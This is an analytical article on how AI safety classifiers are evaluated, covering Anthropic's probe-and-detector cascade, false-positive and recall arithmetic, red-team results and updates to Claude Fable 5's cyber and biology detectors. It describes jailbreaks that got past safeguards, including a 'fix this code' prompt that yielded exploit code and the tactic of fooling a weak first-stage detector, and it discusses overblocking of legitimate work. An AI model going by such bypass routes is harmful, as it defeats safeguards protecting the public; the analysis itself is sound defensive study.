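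This detector cost 50% more to run than the old pair. Anthropic then put a cheaper detector in front of it, and in the final version that first stage is a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a detector built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The final score for those exchanges combines both stages:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{detector}}$$

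where each $z$ is a score before its conversion into a probability. According to Anthropic, the whole system would add roughly 1% to the compute for Claude Opus 4.0.

One flag stops the reply, so a single odd token could cause a false alarm, and the risk grows with the length of the reply. The researchers therefore trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 consecutive tokens. They also gave more weight in training to the points where the probe's harm score was highest. As a result, training heavily penalizes a high score on a harmless exchange, but does not penalize a low score on the harmless opening of a harmful one.

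To compare designs, the researchers set every detector to refuse 0.1% of WildChat and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from human red teamers. At that setting, the best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks. It beat the smaller of two dedicated detectors and nearly matched the larger one, built from Haiku 4.5. Combining the probe with the Haiku detector worked best, because their mistakes overlapped less than those of the two dedicated detectors.

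This matched comparison has two weaknesses. First, the researchers chose the weights for each combination using the same attacks they tested on, though equal weights would have done nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku detector. Second, the match holds only for WildChat, and the probe raised more false alarms than the dedicated detectors on harmless scientific requests. *The Entanglement Wall* used harmless twins to show a similar problem in probes on other models.

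Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker has less control over a model's internal state than over its output. The suffix attacks that evaded internal detectors in the study by Tehabsim and colleagues are a reason for caution, though that study used much smaller models.

### How errors combine in a cascade

An attack must get a flag from both stages before the system blocks it. Overall recall is therefore the share of attacks that the first stage passes on, multiplied by the share of those that the second stage flags:

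$$\text{recall} = r_1 \times r_{2 \mid 1}$$

If the probe sends 98% of attacks to the second stage, and the second stage flags 97% of those, overall recall is 95%. A perfect second stage would raise it only to 98%, because the attacks that the probe misses never reach it. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, an attacker who can get the weak first detector to rate a prompt as harmless with high confidence also gets past the strong second one.

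False positives combine in the same way, which is why a cascade is attractive. On live traffic the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges and the system refused 0.05%, so the second stage confirmed about one in 110 of the exchanges the probe flagged. A probe that refused 5.5% of exchanges on its own would be unusable on a public chatbot. It can still have a low threshold and high recall as a first stage, because a false alarm there leads only to a second check.

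The second factor in the formula is the second stage's recall on attacks that the first stage flagged, so it has to be measured on those attacks. Multiplying the 96.0% and 83.8% that OpenAI reports for ChatGPT agent's two detectors would be wrong, because the figures come from different test sets. Even on a single test set, multiplying the stages' separate recalls assumes that their errors are independent. With separate recalls of 98% and 97%, the cascade could catch between 95% and 97% of attacks.

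A cascade can perform better than its second stage alone. Cunningham and colleagues saw small gains, which they attribute to a first stage that removed many false positives but few real attacks. They doubt the gains would hold if attackers looked for prompts that the first stage doesn't flag.

Other designs let the first stage flag some items without passing them to the second. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes Google's version, which sends an item to a more compute-intensive model only if its first-stage score falls between two thresholds. The cascade that Mayoral-Vilches tested on WildJailbreak also passes on only the items that score between two thresholds.

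### From 0.38% to 0.05%

Anthropic measured the 0.05% rate in a shadow deployment, in which a detector scores live traffic without acting on it. The deployment covered traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026. *Constitutional Classifiers++* calls the result "substantially lower than the 0.38%" from the earlier paper. The 87% drop in Anthropic's public post is calculated from the same two figures.

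The new figure is the share of all queries that the detectors flag. The old figure, 0.38%, is the increase in refusals, so it leaves out conversations that the model would have refused anyway. The old detectors' total must have been at least 0.38%, which makes the comparison unfair to the new system. The difference in scope probably does too, because the old detectors covered only chemical weapons. The first-generation system that covered all CBRN topics refused about 1.74% of traffic.

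Other differences could make the new system's rate look lower. The old figure is a share of conversations, and the new one is a share of queries. If a typical conversation has five queries, a rate of 0.05% per query means that between 0.05% and 0.25% of conversations get a refusal. The earlier sample came from people chatting on Claude.ai, while the later one is described only as production traffic. If that includes queries sent from programmers' own software, many of them will be unrelated to chemistry or biology.

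The same paper includes a better comparison. Anthropic built its own version of the last-generation system and reports that version's refusal rate on live traffic alongside the rates for the three newer designs.

| System | Compute overhead, last generation = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
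| Single exchange detector | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system's refusal rate is 0.050%, down 32% from 0.073%. That is 500 refusals per million queries instead of 730. The two-stage cascade without a probe would refuse fewer, at 360 per million.

Even these rates come from different periods, and traffic changes from month to month. Running all four systems on the same stored month of traffic would remove that problem. The reduction in compute is much larger than any of these differences and doesn't depend on them.

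### When a block rate can stand in for the FPR

Anthropic's post describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", which would make it an FPR. The paper's definition is the share of all queries refused, which makes it a block rate. With $B$ for the block rate and $\pi$ for the base rate, the block-rate formula from the first section rearranges to

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{B - \pi\cdot\text{recall}}{1-\pi}$$

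The two rates are nearly equal when attacks are rare, but how rare they have to be depends on $B$. This table is calculated with a recall of 95% and a block rate of 0.05%.

| Base rate | Attacks among blocked queries | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 0.050% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.9% | 0.049% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 19% | 0.041% |
| 1 in 2,500 | 76% | 0.012% |

The approximation works only when the base rate is small compared with the block rate. The 2025 prototype refused 44% of traffic, so even one attack in every hundred queries would hardly have mattered. If a system refuses one query in 2,000, however, one attack in every 10,000 queries would account for a fifth of the refusals, assuming all attacks are blocked. As detectors improve, their block rates become less accurate estimates of their FPRs, though they remain upper bounds.

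An operator can correct for this without knowing the base rate. The middle column of the table is precision, and when attacks are rare,

$$\text{FPR} \approx B \times (1 - \text{precision})$$

If reviewers read 200 blocked queries and find 40 attacks, precision is 20% and the FPR is about 0.04%.

A sudden change in traffic can also make the block rate misleading. On a service with a million queries a day, a block rate of 0.05% means 500 blocks. One attacker using a script to send 500 easily recognised jailbreaks would double that day's block rate without changing the FPR. A fall in the block rate could likewise mean fewer false alarms, fewer attacks or a new attack that the detector misses.

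The formula also assumes that reviewers can tell attacks from harmless queries. CBS News reported on five cases in which Anthropic banned users whose work could have supported biological weapons development (*Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development*). The users were working scientists, and Anthropic said it couldn't assert that they intended harm. Blocking one of their queries could count as a true positive if reviewers judge by dangerous content, but as a false positive if they judge by intent. At 500 blocks per million queries, a few such users who send many queries could shift the estimate.

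### Whether the new system catches more attacks

The two papers' robustness figures are not directly comparable. The earlier paper's main measure is the share of synthetic prompts that succeed, which is 4.4% with detectors. The later paper counts high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand red-team queries, and the final system has 0.005. Charting these figures together as 44 and 0.005 per thousand would wrongly suggest that the system had become nearly 9,000 times as robust.

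The figures measure different things. In the synthetic test, every prompt that gets a harmful answer counts as a success. In the red teaming, a vulnerability is a method that gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. An attacker may send thousands of queries while developing one such method, and the denominator includes all of them.

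Anthropic's public demo of the first-generation system shows that the gap is large even within one generation. For a week in February 2025, 339 participants who passed at least one level attacked a model with chemical-weapons detectors in more than 300,000 chats. Four of them passed all eight levels, one with a method that Anthropic accepted as a universal jailbreak. That is about 0.013 successes per thousand chats, whereas a closely related system let through 44 synthetic prompts per thousand.

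Success rates aren't comparable across prompt sets either. Without detectors, 86% of the synthetic prompts succeeded, but about 14% of a sample of the human red teamers' queries did. Many red teamers had reworded their questions so heavily to avoid the detectors that the answers were no longer harmful.

The vulnerability rates in the later paper share a definition, so they can be compared, but they rest on very few events. The last-generation system had 13 vulnerabilities in about 695,000 queries, and the final system had one in about 198,000. When one event is observed, the 95% interval for the expected number runs from 0.025 to 5.6, which puts the final system's rate between 0.0001 and 0.028 per thousand queries. That range includes the last-generation system's rate of 0.0187. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, a split at least this favourable to the final system would happen by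 chance about 15% of the time.

The conditions also changed between campaigns. For the two most recent systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria, raised the top bounty to $35,000, and rewarded universal attacks more heavily. These changes should have helped the attackers. But Anthropic also stopped charging queries against a limited credit. Attackers with free queries may send more of them for each vulnerability they find, which lowers the rate of vulnerabilities per query. The guarded model changed as well, and a newer model may refuse more attacks by itself.

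Anthropic didn't match thresholds across the four systems in the red teaming. This matters less than usual when comparing the old and new generations, because the new one has both fewer refusals and a lower vulnerability rate. It matters more when comparing the two-stage cascade with the version that has a probe. The vulnerability rate fell from 0.0088 to 0.0051 with the probe, but refusals rose from 0.036% to 0.050%, so a lower threshold could explain part of the gain. The matched tests at 0.1% on WildChat are better evidence that the probe helps, but they use stored attacks from people who weren't trying to get past the probe.

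## Two updates to Claude Fable 5's classifiers: each reports half of the trade-off

Anthropic published figures on both robustness and refusals for its research systems, though they were hard to compare. It disclosed less about the detectors on Claude Fable 5. On 30 June 2026 it reported how often a new cybersecurity detector blocks one attack technique, but not how often it flags harmless requests. In August it reported how much less often a new biology detector interrupts users, but not how often it misses harmful requests.

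Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected organisations may use because it is good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Like the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Fable 5's safeguards are a cascade that starts with a probe, according to SC Media's report on the system card. When the cascade flags a request, a weaker model answers it, and Anthropic calls this a fallback.

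Three days after the release, the US government applied export controls to both models. It had learned that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also produced code showing how to exploit one. Techzine reported that the prompt was just "fix this code". Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a detector trained against this technique.

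### Over 99% on one technique

The new detector blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic adds that it also flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure for the increase. To judge the update, a reader would need four more things:

- The old detector's block rate on the same test. Amazon's report shows that the technique could succeed, but not how often. A rise from 98% to 99% halves the number of attempts that get through, while a rise from 10% to 99% divides it by 90.
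- The number of test cases. One miss in 101 attempts is "over 99%", but the 95% interval for the block rate would then reach down to 94.6%. With 99 misses in 10,000 attempts, it would reach down only to 98.8%.
- The FPR on ordinary coding requests, before and after. For a programmer who sends 200 requests a day, a rise from 1% to 1.1% adds one interruption every five days. A rise from 1% to 10% adds 18 a day.
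- Recall on other techniques, because training against one attack family can lower recall on others, as it did for MTK.

Outside tests cover part of the last item. FAR.AI combined more than 60 published jailbreak techniques into 1,500 attacks and ran them against each of four leading models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a press release from 29 July, reports no universal jailbreak on Fable 5 and 448 on Grok 4.5. This is good evidence that the safeguards withstand published attacks. But an attack counted as universal only if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, so a count of zero doesn't rule out an attack that worked on 70% of them. The press release doesn't compare the old and new detectors or give an FPR.

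Strong results on known techniques also don't fully predict later results. Anthropic reported at launch that an outside partner had sent Fable 5 harmful single-turn cyber requests before the June release, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and that the model complied with none of them. Amazon's bypass became a government matter within days. The two results are compatible because the partner asked for help with attacks and exploits, while Amazon's prompt looked like ordinary repair work. Anthropic found that weaker models, including some of its own, could identify the same vulnerabilities.

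### 85% fewer fallbacks

At launch, Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries on Fable 5. On 7 August it announced a narrower detector that had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. On recall, it wrote only that it had checked that the detector would "still generally trigger" for harmful content and for biology research with dangerous uses, and "generally" could mean 99% of the time or 80%.

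A fallback isn't necessarily a false positive. Anthropic still means to divert professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so some fallbacks are correct. Let $q$ be the share of fallbacks at launch that were correct in this sense. If both detectors saw the same requests, the new one produced 15 fallbacks for every 100 from the old one. Even if all 15 were correct,

$$\frac{\text{new recall}}{\text{old recall}} \le \frac{0.15}{q}$$

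If 10% of the old fallbacks were correct, recall may not have fallen. If 30% were correct, the new detector catches at most half of what the old one caught. Most people who ask about biology probably want help with health or schoolwork, so the correct share, $q$, may well be below 15%, but only Anthropic can check.

Anthropic also changed what counts as a false positive. In June, when a user asked for help with lab results, the detector blocked the question as Anthropic intended. Under the rules Anthropic rewrote for the August version, the same block is a false positive. Part of the 85% therefore comes from a decision to allow more, which may be a good decision but isn't a gain in accuracy.

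In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which announced the next version of the model, reported that the biology detector fires 85% less often on benign elementary and medical questions. The 85% figure from August covered all biology-related fallbacks. If both figures are exact and describe the same traffic, fallbacks on everything else, including research that Anthropic wants to divert, must also have fallen by 85%. More likely, these benign questions made up nearly all the fallbacks, or one figure is a loose restatement of the other.

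The launch announcement reports that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This is the block rate per session for the cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation detectors together. (Distillation means using a model's answers to train a competing one.) It implies that at most about 5% of benign sessions had a false alarm.

But the average is a poor measure of how often the detector interrupts the people most affected. If 3% of sessions involved biology and the detector interrupted all of them, biology would add only three percentage points to the overall rate. The average also can't be compared directly with the 0.05% from *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which is a share of queries.

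### What else would fit the two announcements

The announcements leave open many possibilities for what happened, as a simple numerical example shows. For the biology update, the example uses the old detector from the first section, whose scores average 0 for benign requests and 2 for requests it should flag. Suppose a test contains 10,000 benign biology questions and 100 harmful requests, and the threshold at launch is low enough to flag 90% of the benign questions.

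| | Benign questions flagged | Harmful requests flagged | Fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 9,000 | 100 | 9,100 |
| Same detector, higher threshold | 1,284 | 81 | 1,365 |
| Better detector | 1,266 | 99 | 1,365 |

Raising the threshold and using a better detector each reduce fallbacks by 85%, and harmful requests still generally trigger the detector after either change. However, the detector with the higher threshold misses 19 harmful requests, while the better detector misses one.

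Even the higher threshold might be sensible. When a detector starts out this broad, raising its threshold can remove many false alarms before recall drops much. Raising it only to 0, for example, would remove 4,000 false alarms and miss about two harmful requests. But a reader can't tell whether Anthropic went past that point, or how far.

The cybersecurity update goes in the opposite direction. In the next table, the first two rows follow the same kind of model, with mean scores of 4 for the reported technique and 3.5 for other techniques. The last two rows are invented.

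| | Recall, reported technique | Recall, other techniques | FPR, coding requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 95% | 88% | 1.0% |
| Same detector, lower threshold | 99.1% | 97% | 4.9% |
| Retrained, other recall unchanged | 99.1% | 88% | 1.2% |
| Retrained, other recall lower | 99.1% | 75% | 1.2% |

All three updates block the reported technique in over 99% of cases and flag more benign requests. Programmers would strongly prefer either retrained detector to the detector with the lower threshold. A security team would want to know which retrained detector it had.

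Anthropic says that it retrained both detectors, so the updates involved more than a threshold change. Retraining changes the scores, so the developer then has to choose a threshold for the new ones, and the final result depends on both the retraining and that choice. In Anthropic's account of the biology update, a diagram shows the boundary moving towards harmful content, and Anthropic also says that the detector is better at judging subtle differences. A matched comparison would separate the effect of moving the boundary from the effect of better judgement.

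### The safety margin and the written rules

Anthropic has a reasonable case for accepting so many false alarms. It sets its detectors to block some requests that are probably benign, a range it calls the safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

The margin is meant to absorb jailbreaks. Suppose that an attacker's wording lowers the score of a request from $s$ to $s - \delta$. The detector still flags it as long as

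$$s - \delta > \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold. Lowering $\tau$ by some amount lets the detector withstand a disguise that lowers the score by that much more. The price is a flag on every benign request that scores between the new threshold and the old one. Anthropic argues that a weak jailbreak therefore gets an attacker only into the margin, where the requests are mostly harmless anyway, and it puts the Amazon technique in this class.

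Anthropic has also published what the cybersecurity detector is supposed to flag, in more detail than most developers do. In a post about Fable 5's safeguards, it divides requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws other models can't find | Block |
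| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws other tools already find | Allow many, block a large fraction as a margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, patching, log analysis | Allow |

With these categories, outsiders could label a test set much as Anthropic would. Recall would be the share of requests in the first two categories that are flagged, and FPR would be the share of benign requests that are flagged. Low-risk dual use is harder to classify because Anthropic would prefer to allow many of these requests but deliberately blocks a large fraction of them. Counting them as negatives could make the FPR look very high, while leaving them out would hide much of the overblocking the margin causes. Reporting a separate rate for this group avoids both problems, as it does for failed jailbreak attempts.

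One of the boundaries also moves over time. Finding a software flaw is high-risk only if other widely available models can't find it. When a competitor releases a stronger model, the same request can become low-risk, and flagging it would then be a false alarm even if the detector hasn't changed.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards from before and after the July update. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agree that both are "extraordinarily strong". This outside evidence about robustness also supports Anthropic's case, though it comes through Anthropic and without numbers. It doesn't cover how often the safeguards divert a programmer's harmless request.

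### A third update: 60% fewer of what?

Anthropic updated the cybersecurity detectors again when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. The announcement describes the improvement in one place as 60% fewer false positives and in another as around 60% fewer interventions per session for users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Interventions include correct flags, so both would fall by the same percentage only if nearly all interventions were false alarms or if correct flags fell just as much.

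The press reports differ in the same way. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports a 60% reduction in false positives, while Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports roughly 60% fewer interventions for some users. The number also matters commercially. Axios quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between models, who said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

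Part of the reduction comes from a new rule that lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code but not develop exploits for them. Some flags that were correct under the June rules have therefore disappeared. To find out how much the detector itself improved, Anthropic would have to score the old and new versions against the same rules.

The starting point is uncertain too. The announcement compares the new safeguards with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", while Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 compares false positives with those at Fable 5's launch. The July update, which came after launch but before the new safeguards, increased false alarms on coding. If there were 100 interventions at launch and 150 after the July update, a 60% cut from the July level would leave 60, which is only 40% fewer than at launch.

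The system card reports separate evaluations of coverage of harmful cyber requests, vulnerability finding and defensive coding, which is a better basis for judging a detector than a single percentage for interventions. The card also states that Fable 5.1 keeps a wide safety margin and that its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5, a less restricted model.

### Whether the rates would help attackers

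A company might withhold recall and FPR because attackers could use them. In June, Anthropic made a related argument about different Fable 5 safeguards, which applied to AI development work and which it had at first hidden from users. It explained in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) that "visible safeguards can be probed" and so take longer to make robust, while hidden ones can be narrower and cause very few false positives. After complaints, Anthropic made the safeguards visible and called its original choice "the wrong tradeoff".

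Some figures would help an attacker more than others. Live scores would help a great deal, because an attacker could change a prompt word by word and watch the score fall. Recall for each attack family would show which technique to try first. Overall recall helps less, but it gives a rough idea of the effort required. An attacker could use such figures to choose the company with the weakest defenses, although FAR.AI already publishes the cost of breaking each model it tests.

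Publishing an overall FPR on ordinary traffic would give attackers almost no help in getting past a detector. Users can also see false alarms, because Fable 5 notifies them of each fallback. The argument for secrecy is therefore strongest for recall by technique and weakest for the overall FPR, which the 30 June announcement omitted.

A company can show sensitive figures to auditors instead of the public. Anthropic has promised to give US government partners early access to its models' safeguards, and to share new safeguards it builds after a significant jailbreak so that the partners can test them independently. However, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

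Outside researchers are another check on detectors, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that they lack a safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which does this kind of testing. Since July, Anthropic has taken reports of cyber jailbreaks on Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Such reports can show that a detector misses something, but not how often, because nobody counts the failed attempts.

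### Grading the misses

Recall counts all misses equally, so a missed request that gets Fable 5 to find a well-known bug lowers recall as much as one that produces a working attack on a power grid. Anthropic's complaint about the June suspension was essentially that the government had no agreed way to tell such cases apart.

Its draft answer is the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. They add up the scores to get a provisional level, which they may raise but not lower. If the jailbreak gives the attacker nothing new, it is CJS-0 whatever its other scores.

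Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model discover the flaw at that time would have been severe, assuming no other tool could have found it. The same output would be rated CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, released a similar scheme, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reviewers score each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four criteria. Capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. The combined rating runs from low to critical, and the capability gain score limits how high or low it can be. Version 1.0 is open for comments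 until 21 December, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then.

Both scales help a company decide which jailbreak to fix first, and could help a government decide whether one justifies an export ban. They can't replace recall, because they grade a technique that someone has already found. "Likelihood" in the Forum's framework means how easily an attacker could find and use the technique, not the share of attempts that the detector misses. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws on two separate scores from software security: CVSS, which rates how severe a flaw is, and EPSS, which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit it.

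A severity rating also doesn't measure false alarms. A detector that blocked every request would have no jailbreaks to rate, but it would also block every legitimate request. Both scales measure capability gain relative to the tools available at the time, so a company's record could improve when competitors release stronger models, even if its own detector hasn't changed.

Severity is more useful as a weight on the misses. If attackers make $n_j$ attempts of type $j$, the detector's recall on them is $r_j$, and each success does harm $h_j$, the expected harm is

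$$\sum_j n_j\,(1 - r_j)\,h_j$$

Suppose a test has 9,000 attempts at CJS-1 and 1,000 at CJS-4, and each level is five times as harmful as the one below. If a missed CJS-1 attempt does one unit of harm, a missed CJS-4 attempt does 125. One detector misses 900 CJS-1 attempts and one CJS-4 attempt. Another misses 90 CJS-1 attempts and 10 CJS-4 attempts. The second has higher recall, 99% against 91%, but its misses do 1,340 units of harm, compared with 1,025 for the first. The ranking depends on the factor of five, which neither scale specifies, and on the miss rates at the two levels, which a severity rating doesn't measure.
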